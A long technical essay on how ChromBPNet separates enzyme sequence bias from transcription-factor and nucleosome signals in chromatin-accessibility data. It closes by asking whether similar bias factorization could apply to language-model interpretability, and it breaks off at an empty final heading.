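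One missing footprint could still come from a model that misses too many footprints, but the results from other cell lines make this less likely. K562 cells do make GATA1, and there the corrected model showed a footprint for the joint motif of GATA1 and its partner TAL1. Pampari and colleagues found that footprints also matched gene expression for HNF4A in liver cancer cells and for factors specific to three other lines. CTCF and SP1, which are active in all five lines, left similar footprints in each.

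The shapes of the uncorrected ATAC-seq footprints, by contrast, did not vary with cell type. This makes sense if they came mostly from the enzyme, Tn5, which has much the same preferences in a liver cell as in a white blood cell.

### Two enzymes in the same kind of cell

If correcting for enzyme bias leaves only the biological signal, two experiments on the same cells should agree better after correction, even when they use different enzymes. Karabacak Calviello and colleagues had shown that Tn5 and DNase-I prefer different DNA sequences, so results from the two assays can be used to check each other.

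In the earlier four-position example, the true profile was (0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3), and an enzyme that preferred the first two positions turned it into about (0.545, 0.182, 0.136, 0.136). A second enzyme with the opposite preference would give about (0.107, 0.036, 0.429, 0.429). The Jensen–Shannon distance between these two profiles is 0.52, even though the chromatin is the same. Dividing each profile by its own enzyme's preference recovers the true profile, and the distance falls to 0.

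Pampari and colleagues trained separate models on ATAC-seq and DNase-seq data from K562 and compared them on 30,000 peaks that the two assays shared.

| Compared between the two assays | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Measured profiles | 0.81 |
| Predicted profiles, uncorrected | 0.58 |
| Predicted profiles, corrected | 0.26 |
| Profile contribution scores, uncorrected | 0.15 |
| Profile contribution scores, corrected | 0.10 |

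The drop from 0.81 to 0.58 occurs because a network's predictions smooth out the noise in measured profiles, which contain so few reads per position that two of them can look very different by chance. Only the further drop to 0.26 reflects the correction. The distance between count contribution scores stayed the same, as expected if the enzyme affects only the profile.

A fall in distance alone doesn't show that the split worked, because a correction that erased everything would leave two flat profiles with a distance of 0. But across factor motifs, footprint depths from the two assays had a correlation of 0.98, which requires both models to have kept the differences between factors.

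The two assays still differed after the correction. DNase-seq footprints were deeper and narrower, at 25 to 35 letters wide compared with 35 to 40 for ATAC-seq. Pampari and colleagues attribute this partly to size, since Tn5 is larger than DNase-I and can't cut as close to a bound factor. The bias model shouldn't remove this difference, because it isn't a preference for particular sequences.

I put more weight on this agreement than on agreement between two models of the same assay. When Pampari and colleagues trained models on subsets of one GM12878 dataset, the predicted profiles stayed close to those of the model trained on all 572 million reads. But the same enzyme had made every cut, and the subset models all used the same bias model, so they could easily have shared an error. Models of two different assays can also share errors, for example if both enzymes avoid the same sequences and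 neither bias model captures this, but they share fewer.

### Comparing scores with direct binding data

ChIP-seq measures binding more directly, by pulling out and sequencing the DNA attached to one chosen protein. Pampari and colleagues used contribution scores from BPNet networks trained on ChIP-seq data to estimate how much each motif site adds to a factor's binding. For CTCF in liver cancer cells, these scores had a correlation above 0.89 with ChromBPNet's contribution scores, 0.2 with TOBIAS's footprint scores, and −0.1 with the total number of reads in the peak. The pattern was similar across a wider set of 72 motif-factor pairs.

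This result supports ChromBPNet's explanations, but it is much weaker evidence that the split worked. The 0.89 figure is based on count contribution scores, which bias correction doesn't change, so the uncorrected network should have done about as well. ChromBPNet's profile scores also beat the alternatives, which is more relevant to the split.

The comparison also favours ChromBPNet in some ways. The reference scores come from a closely related network interpreted in the same way, so both sets of scores could reflect how well a site matches the CTCF motif. Where several ChIP-seq experiments were available, Pampari and colleagues reported the highest correlation. They also kept only motif sites within 20 letters of the centre of a ChIP-seq peak, and nearly all of these sites are probably bound. The test therefore measures how well each method predicts binding strength, whereas footprinting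 tools are mainly meant to separate bound sites from unbound ones.

### Correcting the data before training

A simpler alternative to the frozen bias model is to correct the data first and then train an ordinary network. Two established footprinting tools can do the correction. *Identification of transcription factor binding sites using ATAC-seq* introduced HINT-ATAC, which estimates Tn5's preference with a statistical model in which the letters at different positions can depend on one another. *ATAC-seq footprinting unravels kinetics of transcription factor binding during zygotic genome activation* introduced TOBIAS, which uses a table of preferences for pairs of letters to calculate how many cuts to expect from the enzyme alone, then subtracts these from the observed cuts.

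Pampari and colleagues corrected GM12878 data with each tool and trained the large network on the results, without a bias model. In both cases, some enzyme bias remained in the predicted profiles, in the motifs from the profile explanations and in the marginal footprints.

This could mean that correcting the data beforehand is a bad idea, or just that the tools' estimates of the bias weren't good enough. To distinguish between these explanations, Pampari and colleagues replaced the bias model's profile in ChromBPNet with TOBIAS's estimate, passed through one trainable filter 75 letters wide. Bias remained, and this version did worse than one whose bias model was a network with a single filter, which also left bias behind. A bias model trained on naked DNA fell short too. So the ChromBPNet architecture needs an accurate estimate of the enzyme's preference to remove the bias.

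The comparison put the older tools at some disadvantage, because their developers built them to find footprints, not to prepare training data for neural networks. Pampari and colleagues also trained these comparison models on only one of their five divisions of the chromosomes.

They ran all of these comparisons themselves, using checks they had designed. This is normal in the field, and tools tend to perform best in their own developers' evaluations. The HINT-ATAC paper reports that HINT-ATAC outperformed its competitors, and the TOBIAS paper reports the same for TOBIAS, based on 217 pairs of ATAC-seq and ChIP-seq datasets. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) is newer work on how each letter affects each output position. It shares an author, Kundaje, with the ChromBPNet preprint.

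### Tests by other groups

Cakmakci and Li, who weren't involved in building ChromBPNet, tested it differently. They hid letters of a DNA sequence and trained a network to guess them from the cut profile. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When they hid every letter, the network recovered about 50% from measured ATAC-seq profiles. It recovered 68 to 72% from predicted profiles, whether the predictions came from an uncorrected BPNet or from AlphaGenome, a much larger model that predicts thousands of kinds of genomic measurement. When they hid only 10 to 20% of the letters, it recovered about 68% of them from measured profiles and at least 99% from predicted ones.

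ChromBPNet's corrected profiles revealed far fewer DNA letters than the other predictions, and nearly as few as the measured data. Its bias model's profiles still revealed many letters, even in peaks, where it had never been trained. The uncorrected BPNet had the same architecture as the residual model and a closely matched training setup, so the frozen bias model is probably why the corrected profiles revealed fewer letters. It seems to have captured much of the letter-by-letter dependence that the residual model would otherwise have learned.

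But this measure isn't specific to enzyme bias, because any correction that flattened the profiles would also make letters harder to recover. The similarity to measured data could be partly a coincidence, since measured profiles contain Tn5's bias and a lot of noise, while the corrected predictions should contain little of either.

It is harder to explain why letters were roughly as easy to recover from the corrected predictions in peaks as in background regions and in shuffled DNA, where most motifs no longer exist. With measured profiles, recovery was easier in peaks than in background regions. Some of what the residual model learned from the sequence may therefore have little to do with binding sites. It could be leftover enzyme bias or a response to the DNA's general composition.

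Tn5's preferences may also vary between samples. *Robust footprinting with sample-specific Tn5 bias correction* presents TraceBIND, a footprinting tool that estimates the bias separately for each sample from cuts in mitochondrial DNA, which serves as a stand-in for naked DNA. In their replies to reviewers, published in Nature Communications' *Peer Review File* (2026), the tool's developers report that in their own comparison it produced 20 to 60 times fewer false positives than existing methods, with similar sensitivity. They also found substantial differences in Tn5 bias between samples prepared with the same commercial kit. A bias model that passes every test in GM12878 could therefore leave bias behind in another sample, and Pampari and colleagues advise repeating the checks when reusing a bias model on new data.

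## Where can a bias model be learned, and when does it take biology with it?

ChromBPNet's bias model has to learn from data in which little besides the enzyme's preference affects where it cuts. *Bias model training*, a page of the software's documentation, sets three conditions. The model must learn the enzyme's motif, must not learn any transcription factor's motif, and must be trained on regions with roughly the same base composition as peaks. A single setting controls all three, a fraction that is multiplied by the first percentile of read counts in peaks to give the maximum number of reads allowed in a background region.

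### Too many reads or too few

Suppose 99% of peaks have more than 100 reads. With a fraction of 0.8, the bias model trains on background regions with up to 80 reads. With a fraction of 0.5, it trains on regions with up to 50. Regions near the higher cutoff are more likely to be weakly open and bound by transcription factors.

If the fraction is too high, the bias model learns the factors' motifs as well as the enzyme's. In the earlier four-position example, a bias model that had learned both the enzyme's preference and the protein's footprint would predict (0.545, 0.182, 0.136, 0.136) on its own. That prediction matches the observed cuts, so the best residual profile is flat. The combined prediction is just as accurate, but the footprint is missing from the model that researchers interpret.

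If the fraction is too low, few background regions are left, and their base composition may no longer match that of peaks. In ChromBPNet's FAQ, Pampari explains that the bias model then learns a preference for As and Ts that doesn't hold in peaks. Suppose two peaks have 400 reads each, but one is rich in A and T and the other in G and C. If the scaled bias model predicts 100 reads for the first and 20 for the second, the residual model has to account for the remaining 300 and 380. It learns that Gs and Cs make DNA more accessible, although the two peaks are equally open.

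To find a fraction that avoids both problems, Pampari and colleagues train a bias model, interpret it with DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco, and look for transcription factor motifs in both the count and profile explanations. If they find any, they lower the fraction and train again. They started at 0.8 for the preprint. The FAQ recommends starting at 0.5 for ATAC-seq and 0.8 for DNase-seq and changing the fraction in steps of 0.1. If the bias model has no transcription factor motifs but prefers As and Ts, the FAQ recommends raising the fraction.

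A mismatch in composition is harder to see in a list of motifs, so the software also checks how the bias model's predicted counts correlate with the measured counts in peaks. This correlation should be weak because the enzyme has little effect on the total number of reads in a peak. For Pampari and colleagues' GM12878 model, it was −0.16, compared with 0.60 in background regions. A strongly negative value means that the bias model tends to predict fewer reads in peaks that have more. This can happen when the model predicts more reads for sequences rich in A and T, because many of the most open peaks are rich in G and C.

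Stanford's quality reports set the first warning level at −0.3. Between −0.3 and −0.5, users should check the residual model's ten most common motifs. If more than three are rich in G and C, the bias model has probably learned the wrong composition and needs retraining. Otherwise, users can keep it. Below −0.5, the software does not train the residual model. These levels are rules of thumb, and a usable model can fall in the warning range. The bias model in one Stanford report scored −0.45, though each of its nine most common profile motifs most closely matched a Tn5 motif.

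### When both problems appear at once

The procedure assumes that some fraction satisfies all the conditions, but two Stanford runs on the same dataset suggest that sometimes none does. Stanford's *Bias model training and quality check report* for a fraction of 0.7 lists seven motifs in the count explanations, five of which have the transcription factors SP1 or SP2 as their closest match. The profile explanations looked much better, and their ten most common motifs all resembled Tn5's. The correlation in peaks was −0.51, just past the level at which the software stops.

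At a fraction of 0.4, Stanford's report no longer shows SP1 or SP2, and none of the count motifs closely matches a known factor. But the correlation in peaks is still −0.51, and the correlation in background regions, which should be positive, has fallen from 0.28 to −0.12. The two remedies now conflict, because raising the fraction to correct the correlation could bring the SP motifs back.

The profile output hardly changed between the runs. Both bias models scored 0.26 in peaks, on a scale where 0 is a flat profile and 1 is a perfect one. The problem was therefore in the count output, which enzyme bias affects least.

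LabMiceNoveda, a user of the software, reported a similar case with ATAC-seq data from treated and untreated samples. With a fraction of 0.5, both bias models learned known transcription factor motifs and had correlations of about −0.6 in peaks. The user then tried five other fractions between 0.3 and 0.8. In one untreated sample, only 5% of reads fell in peaks. When peaks stand out so little from their surroundings, there may be no read cutoff that separates bound DNA from unbound DNA.

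The search for unwanted motifs in a bias model also depends on recognising them. An analyst who finds the CTCF motif knows to retrain the model, but could mistake the motif of an uncatalogued factor for the enzyme's own sequence preference. The residual model would then miss an undiscovered motif, the kind of finding researchers hope to get from it.

### Naked DNA or closed chromatin

A laboratory can avoid the cutoff by removing all protein from the DNA before adding the enzyme. PRINT, another footprinting tool, learns its bias model from this naked DNA. No transcription factors are bound to it, so the model can't learn where they bind, and nobody has to check the model against a list of known motifs. The laboratory can also sequence a small amount of naked DNA very deeply, whereas a background region may have only a few dozen reads spread over 1,000 positions. Since the open DNA in a peak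 is largely free of nucleosomes, one might also expect naked DNA to resemble it more closely than closed chromatin does.

Pampari and colleagues found otherwise when they compared the two sources for Tn5. Even with the base composition of the training regions matched, the bias model trained on naked DNA learned motifs with stronger preferences for A and T at certain positions. When they used it to correct GM12878 data, the residual model's motifs were contaminated with Gs and Cs. A low cutoff produces the same symptom, probably for the same reason. If the bias model overstates the enzyme's preference for As and Ts, the residual model compensates with Gs and Cs. Marginal footprints also showed that some Tn5 bias remained.

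A bias model trained on closed chromatin from HepG2, a liver cancer line, did not cause this contamination in GM12878. Its motifs looked the same as those of a bias model trained on GM12878 itself. Pampari and colleagues concluded that naked DNA doesn't fully capture how Tn5 behaves in chromatin, which agrees with earlier findings by HINT-ATAC's developers.

However, the naked-DNA data came from a public archive, while the background regions came from the same kind of experiment as the peaks. Differences in the enzyme preparation or reaction conditions could account for some of the gap. A fairer test would treat naked DNA and chromatin from the same cells with the same batch of Tn5. For now, the comparison shows that one naked-DNA dataset was a poor substitute for background regions. It also supports using background regions in practice, since every ATAC-seq experiment already contains them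 and they share any peculiarities of its protocol.

Unlike naked DNA, much of closed chromatin is wound around nucleosomes, which form more readily on some DNA sequences than on others. A bias model trained on closed chromatin could learn some of the nucleosomes' sequence preferences along with Tn5's, and the residual model would then miss them. This matters little to someone looking for transcription factor motifs, but it would be a loss to someone studying nucleosomes.

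### One bias model for 203 cell types

If bias models carry over between cell types, a laboratory can train one carefully and reuse it. Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*. They measured accessibility and gene activity in 817,740 fetal cells from 12 organs and sorted the cells into 203 types. They then trained a bias model on one type of heart cell, with a fraction of 0.4, and confirmed that it had learned Tn5 motifs but no transcription factor motifs. They used this bias model in all 1,015 of their ChromBPNet models, which covered five divisions of the chromosomes for each of the 203 cell types.

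Liu and colleagues kept 945 of these models, covering 189 cell types. They dropped four cell types because the models predicted counts poorly, generally those with few reads, and ten because the models had learned mostly repetitive, low-complexity motifs. Across the models they kept, the median correlation between predicted and measured counts in held-out peaks was 0.78.

The atlas shows that reusing a bias model is practical, but it is a weak test of whether the correction worked in every cell type. Liu and colleagues computed contribution scores only for counts, which Tn5 bias barely affects, so their catalogue of 508 motifs might have looked much the same even if the bias model had fitted some organs badly. A mismatch in base composition would affect counts more. Liu and colleagues discarded 107 other motifs that were noisy, repetitive or dominated by the letter pair CG. A composition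 mismatch could produce such motifs, but so could sparse data.

The conditions for reuse were also favourable because all the samples went through the same laboratory protocol. The ChromBPNet FAQ recommends choosing a pretrained bias model from the same protocol. If there are several, it recommends the one from the most similar sample or the one with the most reads. However, TraceBIND's developers found that even samples prepared with the same kit can differ in their Tn5 bias, so a reused model still needs to be checked.

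### When no part of the genome is free of biology

Some experiments have no suitable background regions. MNase-seq uses the enzyme MNase to digest the DNA between nucleosomes. The fragments that survive are about as long as the DNA on one nucleosome, and their two ends show where the nucleosome sat. MNase cuts more readily at As and Ts, so the ends also reflect enzyme bias. Nucleosomes cover most of the genome, so nearly every region contains both signals, and a cutoff on the number of reads can't separate them.

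McAnany and colleagues solved this by looking at where each DNA letter has its effect. An ordinary profile score averages a letter's effects over the whole window. Their method, PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution), instead uses DeepSHAP to compute a separate score $P_{i\to j}$ for the effect of the letter at position $i$ on the predicted logit at position $j$.

They plot these scores as a heatmap, with input letters on the horizontal axis and output positions on the vertical. A transcription factor motif that opens the surrounding chromatin affects many output positions, so it appears as a vertical stripe. Enzyme bias affects only cuts near the letters that cause it, so it appears as a narrow band along the diagonal, where $i$ and $j$ are nearly equal.

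McAnany and colleagues first tried this on ATAC-seq data from fruit fly embryos, for which they already had a ChromBPNet-style correction. At an enhancer (a stretch of DNA that boosts a gene's activity) near the gene *sog*, the combined model's heatmap had a strong diagonal band that overshadowed three fainter stripes. The stripes came from motifs for Zelda, a pioneer factor, and the middle one extended over about 800 letters. The bias model's heatmap showed only the band, and the residual model's showed only the stripes. These heatmaps show the split more directly than a list of motifs does, because they show where in the profile the letters affect each model's prediction.

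### Subtracting one end from the other

For MNase-seq, McAnany and colleagues used data from yeast, whose small genome makes very deep sequencing affordable. They trained a network to predict the left and right ends of the fragments as two separate profiles. Each profile's heatmap had a diagonal band where the enzyme had cut and fainter scores from letters that influence the nucleosome.

They reasoned that a letter that shifts a nucleosome shifts both of its ends, so it should affect both predictions equally. A letter that only attracts or repels MNase should affect just the nearby end. For a letter $i$ close to the left end at position $j$, let $N_i$ be its contribution through the nucleosome and $B_i$ its contribution through enzyme bias. With the right end a distance $\Delta$ away,

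$$P^{\text{left}}_{i\to j} = N_i + B_i, \qquad P^{\text{right}}_{i\to j+\Delta} = N_i,$$

and subtracting the second from the first leaves $B_i$. If a letter has a score of 0.5 for the left end and 0.1 for the right end, its nucleosome contribution is 0.1 and its bias contribution is 0.4. Near the right end, the same subtraction works in reverse.

To use this, they needed to know how far apart the ends are, so they slid one heatmap along the other, ignoring the area near the cuts, and looked for the best match. The best match was at an offset of 179 letters, close to the average fragment length. They then subtracted one aligned heatmap from the other and set every score more than 13 letters from the diagonal to zero, reasoning that enzyme bias doesn't reach that far.

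McAnany and colleagues then turned the remaining scores into a profile. Contribution scores add up to the change from the reference, so the bias scores for position $j$ sum to the bias logit at that position minus the reference value. They assume this value is the same at every position, so leaving it out doesn't change the softmax. The resulting synthetic bias track estimates where MNase would cut if only its own preferences mattered.

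The remaining steps follow ChromBPNet. A bias model is trained on the synthetic track and frozen, and then a residual model is trained on the real data. Computing the track for the whole yeast genome took several days on three high-end graphics processors, so doing the same for the much larger human genome would be impractical. But a bias model trained on about 1,500 regions worked as well as one trained on all 10,320, so the method doesn't need a full track.

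### How much enzyme bias was left

To measure what remained, McAnany and colleagues averaged the PISA scores of all pairs of positions that are the same distance apart:

$$\text{BAT}(\Delta) = \operatorname{mean}_i\, P_{i\to i+\Delta}.$$

They call the resulting graph a base attribution total (BAT) plot. Enzyme bias appears as a sharp spike near the cut, and a good correction flattens the spike. In *Supplementary Information for Positional Interpretation of Cis-Regulatory Code and Nucleosome Organization*, McAnany, Weilert and colleagues give the spike's height for four approaches. One of them, seqOutBias, is a statistical tool that corrects the data before a network is trained.

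| Approach | Height of the spike |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.87 |
| Bias model trained on naked DNA | 0.23 |
| Data corrected with seqOutBias | 0.07 |
| Bias model trained on the synthetic track | 0.03 |

The naked-DNA correction did worst of the three, as it had for Tn5. Mismatched experiments are a less likely explanation here, because the naked DNA and the chromatin data came from the same earlier study. MNase also seems to behave differently on naked DNA. The bias model trained on it had a spike of 1.01, higher than the 0.87 in uncorrected chromatin data, and gave some weight to letters well inside the fragments. One possible reason is that a fragment survives only if MNase doesn't cut it in the middle, and naked DNA has no nucleosome to protect it. McAnany and colleagues rescale the bias model's output to fit the chromatin data before freezing the model, but rescaling can't correct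 a model that has learned the wrong sequence preferences.

The BAT plot somewhat favors the synthetic track. McAnany and colleagues built the track on the assumption that enzyme bias acts only near the cut, and the plot shows leftover bias only in the same place, so an enzyme preference that depended on more distant letters would appear in neither. Under the same assumption, a real biological effect on only one end of a nucleosome, which can occur when the nucleosome is partly unwrapped, would look like bias. They found that restricting the training data to regions with uniform fragment lengths made no difference to the bias model, so partial nucleosomes are probably not a large problem here.

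They also checked directly whether the bias model had learned any biology. In yeast, nucleosomes line up in a regular pattern around the starts of genes. A bias model that had learned about nucleosomes should partly reproduce this pattern, but theirs predicted a nearly flat profile there. None of the 40 motifs it had learned resembled a biological one.

The same check shows that a small alignment error can let biology into the bias model. Any distance between 174 and 184 letters gave good results. At larger distances, the nucleosome contributions no longer cancelled, and the bias model showed a symmetrical pattern around gene starts. Such a bias model would remove part of the nucleosome signal from the residual model.

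After correction, the most prominent motifs included runs of As and the motifs of Abf1 and Reb1, two factors known to position nucleosomes. The runs of As seem to reflect biology rather than leftover bias from MNase's preference for As and Ts. They are known to resist bending around a nucleosome, and their effects in the PISA plots spread over neighbouring nucleosomes instead of staying at the cut.

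McAnany and colleagues also had the model design three sets of mutations to change where nucleosomes sit near the yeast gene *PHO5*, and made each set in living cells. Two had the predicted effect, and in the third the model had predicted a nucleosome wrongly. This is good evidence that the model learned something about real nucleosomes. It is weaker evidence that the correction worked, since a model that had learned both signals might have produced similar designs.

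### A sequence that Tn5 likes and that also affects chromatin

Repeats of the letters CA reflect both enzyme bias and the cell's biology, whereas each motif in the examples so far reflected only one. When McAnany and colleagues lined up CA repeats in the fruit fly ATAC-seq data by sequence alone, they found a spike of cuts at the repeat, and their Tn5 bias model had learned a similar motif. Someone cleaning up a list of motifs by hand could reasonably delete the CA repeat as enzyme bias.

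But the residual model had also learned a CA-repeat motif, with a different effect. At these repeats, it predicted a dip in accessibility about 50 letters wide, with slightly raised shoulders on each side. The shoulders offset the dip, so the repeat barely changed the total count and didn't show up in the count scores at that site. PISA revealed it because the heatmap shows positive and negative effects at different positions separately. When McAnany and colleagues replaced 712 of these repeats with random letters, the predicted dip and shoulders disappeared, while the predicted counts barely changed. Earlier experiments had linked CA repeats to transcription factor binding and enhancer activity, so an effect on chromatin is plausible.

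Bias factorization can handle this case because it separates effects rather than motifs. The bias model learns how many extra cuts a CA repeat attracts in closed chromatin, and the residual model learns how the cuts in open chromatin differ from that. If the bias model had been trained on regions where the dip was also present, it would have learned the sum of the two effects, leaving no dip for the residual model to learn.

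The dip could also come from an error in the bias model. If that model overestimated Tn5's preference for CA repeats in open chromatin, the residual model would have to predict fewer cuts there to compensate. The uncorrected data are evidence against this, since they also show a slight dip at the repeats the model picked out. However, the model picked those repeats partly because it predicted an effect there, and it was trained on data from the same experiment. Measuring the same sites with DNase-I, which has different sequence preferences, would be a better test.

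### What hidden letters reveal about the bias model

A network trained to predict hidden DNA letters from a cut profile could recover many of them from the bias model's profiles, even in peaks. Cakmakci and Li infer that the patterns the bias model learned in background regions transfer to peaks. The test doesn't show whether those patterns are correct, because the profiles of a bias model with an exaggerated preference for As and Ts would also reveal a lot about the sequence.

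The guessing network was right more often and much more confident with most models' predicted profiles than with measured ones. Cakmakci and Li measured its uncertainty by the entropy of its guesses, which is about 1.39 when it gives all four letters equal probability and 0 when it gives one letter all the probability. When 10 to 20% of the letters were hidden, the median entropy of correct guesses was about 0.67 with measured ATAC-seq profiles and about 0.01 with predicted ones.

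Tn5 bias can't be the only reason predicted profiles reveal their sequences, even though ChromBPNet's corrected profiles were the exception. Cakmakci and Li found the same gap between predicted and measured profiles in ChIP-seq, which doesn't use Tn5. With 10 to 20% of the letters hidden, the network recovered about 90% of them when given profiles that BPNet predicted for the factor ELF1, compared with about 42% when given measured profiles. The latter was hardly better than its result with the surrounding DNA letters alone. Noise is probably part of the reason. A model like BPNet computes its profile from the sequence alone, so even tiny differences between positions can hold clues to the letters. In a real experiment, random variation in the reads would hide these differences.

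Cakmakci and Li also varied how much of the profile the guessing network could see. It still recovered many letters from windows of only 16 positions, and it did best when the profile was at full resolution. A short-range enzyme preference would produce this pattern, but so would many transcription factor motifs, which are about as short. Cakmakci and Li advise interpreting the gap conservatively, as a difference their test detects and not a measure of any one cause.

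Making a predicted profile less revealing can also make it less accurate. Cakmakci and Li trained an additional network to edit the profiles predicted by BPNet and AlphaGenome so that they revealed less. This closed only part of the gap with measured profiles, and the edited profiles fitted the data less well, with most of the loss in the strongest peaks. Giving the editing network part of the DNA sequence recovered some of the lost accuracy.

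## What must hold for the split to be valid, and does a language model meet the conditions?

Data from peaks can't show by themselves which part of the signal comes from the enzyme. In logarithms, ChromBPNet's combined profile is the sum of a residual term $a_i$ and a bias term $b_i$, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any numbers $g_i$,

$$a_i + b_i = (a_i - g_i) + (b_i + g_i),$$

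so part of one term can move to the other while the predictions stay the same. In the four-position example, every row of this table predicts the same cuts.

| Residual profile | Bias profile | What the residual profile suggests |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | a protein at position 2 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.545, 0.182, 0.136, 0.136) | no protein |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.783, 0.087, 0.065, 0.065) | a protein at position 1 |

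The bias profile in the middle row is proportional to (0.4, 0.133, 0.1, 0.1), which is the enzyme's true preference after the footprint divides the value at position 2 by three. More reads from the same peaks wouldn't help distinguish the rows, because they would only make the estimate of the same sum more precise. Only the separately trained, frozen bias model singles out the top row.

### Choosing a split by rule

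Other models that add up separate effects have the same problem. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) studies models that add the effects of single variables and of combinations of variables. Effects can move between the two without changing any prediction, so two models can compute the same function and still give contradictory explanations of it. The paper lets a combination keep only the variation that no smaller set of variables can represent. This rule gives a single answer, but only for a specified data distribution.

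A similar rule for language models would attribute as much of a feature's strength as possible to token identity. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in legal text and 0 elsewhere, and the token "court" has no effect of its own. If 90% of the occurrences of "court" are in legal text, the feature's average strength at that token is 0.9. Subtracting this average leaves 0.1 in legal text and −0.9 in a tennis report. If only half of the occurrences are in legal text, the average is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves 0.5 and −0.5. The rule gives a definite answer for each text sample, but in both cases it attributes an effect to the token that the token doesn't have.

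Sometimes no single split is correct. Every DNA sequence has exactly one letter at each position, so adding 1 to the effects of all four letters at a position and subtracting 1 from the model's constant term leaves its predictions unchanged. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* calls such changes "gauge freedoms" and points out that they have no biological meaning, even in principle. Enzyme bias is different because Tn5 prefers some sequences, and an experiment can measure that preference. It is less clear whether a token has an effect of its own inside a language model, or whether any division between token and context is just a convention.

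### Five conditions

For a frozen bias model to recover the right split, and for anyone to know that it has, five things should hold:

- The nuisance signal has its own source. Tn5's preferences come from the enzyme and exist whatever the cell is doing.
- The nuisance signal appears alone in some data, and behaves the same way there as in the data of interest. Background regions roughly satisfy this for Tn5, while naked DNA did worse.
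- The rule for combining the two signals is known. If Tn5 were less selective in open DNA, multiplying by a preference learned in closed chromatin would overcorrect.
- The bias model is too limited to learn the signal. A pattern can move between the two terms only if both networks can represent it.
- Some outside evidence can show that the split is wrong, as GATA1 could have done in cells that don't make it.

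Meeting one condition well can partly make up for meeting another poorly. For example, tuning the cutoff on background reads helps compensate for a bias model that could still learn a motif. For MNase, McAnany and colleagues replaced clean background regions with a stronger assumption about how enzyme and nucleosome effects combine.

### Token identity, frequency, position and formatting

The four candidate signals in a language model meet these conditions unevenly.

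| Signal | Own source? | Appears alone? | Known rule of combination? | Easy to limit the bias model? | Possible outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token identity | Yes, the vocabulary | Partly | Only at the input | Yes, one vector per token | Same token in unrelated senses |
| Frequency | Yes, the training text | No | No | Yes, one number per token | Equally rare tokens from unrelated subjects |
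| Position | Yes, the place in the input | Partly | Only at the input, in some models | Yes, one vector per position | Same passage placed later |
| Formatting | Partly | Partly | No | No | Same content in another layout |

The biggest obstacle is the rule of combination. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the standard picture, in which a language model first writes a token's vector into a shared channel, and each later component reads from the channel and adds its output. The activations are therefore a sum, but what a component adds depends on everything it has read. If a component responds only to "court" in legal text, its output depends on both the token and the context and can't be assigned to either alone. After the first few components, nobody has a formula like ChromBPNet's for combining a token part with a context part.

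It is also hard to find text in which one signal appears alone. A researcher can run the model on a single token with no context, but that token is then also the first in the input, and the model may process it differently in the middle of a paragraph. Naked DNA had much the same weakness. The problem is worse for frequency, because each token has only one frequency in a given training text. Any effect of frequency could therefore be an effect of token identity, and a model with a separate term for each could divide the effect between them in any proportion.

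Formatting often depends on content. People write recipes as numbered lists because recipes have steps, so a bias model trained on numbered lists could also learn something about procedures. Formatting can depend on long stretches of text, as indentation in code does, so a model small enough to miss the content might miss much of the formatting too.

### A model as an instrument and as the object of study

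Even a perfect split would mean something different in a language model. Biologists use ChromBPNet to study cells, so if two networks predict the data equally well, they can use the one that is easier to interpret. A researcher studying a particular language model can't replace it with a more interpretable one, because the findings would then be about the replacement.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed that the two purposes can call for different explanations. They compared two ways of computing Shapley values, the measure that DeepLIFT approximates. The interventional version breaks the correlations between inputs, so an input the model ignores gets no credit. The observational version keeps them, so an ignored input can get credit for being correlated with one the model uses. When they trained a model to predict death within five years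 without giving it body mass index, the observational version still credited body mass index.

That would be a mistake for someone explaining a bank's loan decisions. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more, because its top inputs were ones the model actually used.

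The observational version did better on a biological question. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking found more of the 40, since a sparse model often gives weight to only one gene in a correlated group. They also tried replacing the sparse model with one that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Changing the model is reasonable when the goal is to learn about the genes, and ChromBPNet's redesign is reasonable for the same reason.

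When Pampari and colleagues detach the bias model, they remove something that was never part of the cell. But a language model's representation of position is part of the model itself, so although removing it may make the remaining features easier to read, those features then describe only part of the computation.

### Bias that comes from the interpreter

Some nuisance signals in interpretability do come from outside the model, and these are the closest match to enzyme bias. The text sample is one source. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for SAE features that separated harmful requests from harmless ones. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks, because the harmless dataset contained questions while the harmful examples were all instructions. The feature reflected this difference between the datasets and showed very little about how the model represents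 harm, so the team cleaned the data.

The text used to train an SAE also affects which features it finds. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that an SAE trained on broad text uses its fixed number of features on frequent, generic patterns. They trained SAEs only on medical text, using 195,000 clinical questions and answers, and these SAEs explained up to 20% more of the variance in the activations than SAEs trained on broad text. The language model's weights hadn't changed, so the difference came from how they trained the SAEs.

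Methods for finding circuits can disagree even more. Li and Subramani used two methods to score the components of five language models on six tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. Circuits from the two methods for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while circuits from one of the methods for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Tn5 and DNase-I can similarly give different profiles for the same chromatin.

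The conditions are easier to meet for a language model, because a researcher can keep the model fixed, change the text sample, the method or the SAE's random starting point, and see which findings stay the same. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports such a test on SAE features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Retraining the SAE from a different starting point produced different individual features, but together they covered nearly the same set of directions in the activations. It therefore seems that the directions come from the model and that the SAE determines how they are divided into features.

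### The case for modelling these signals first

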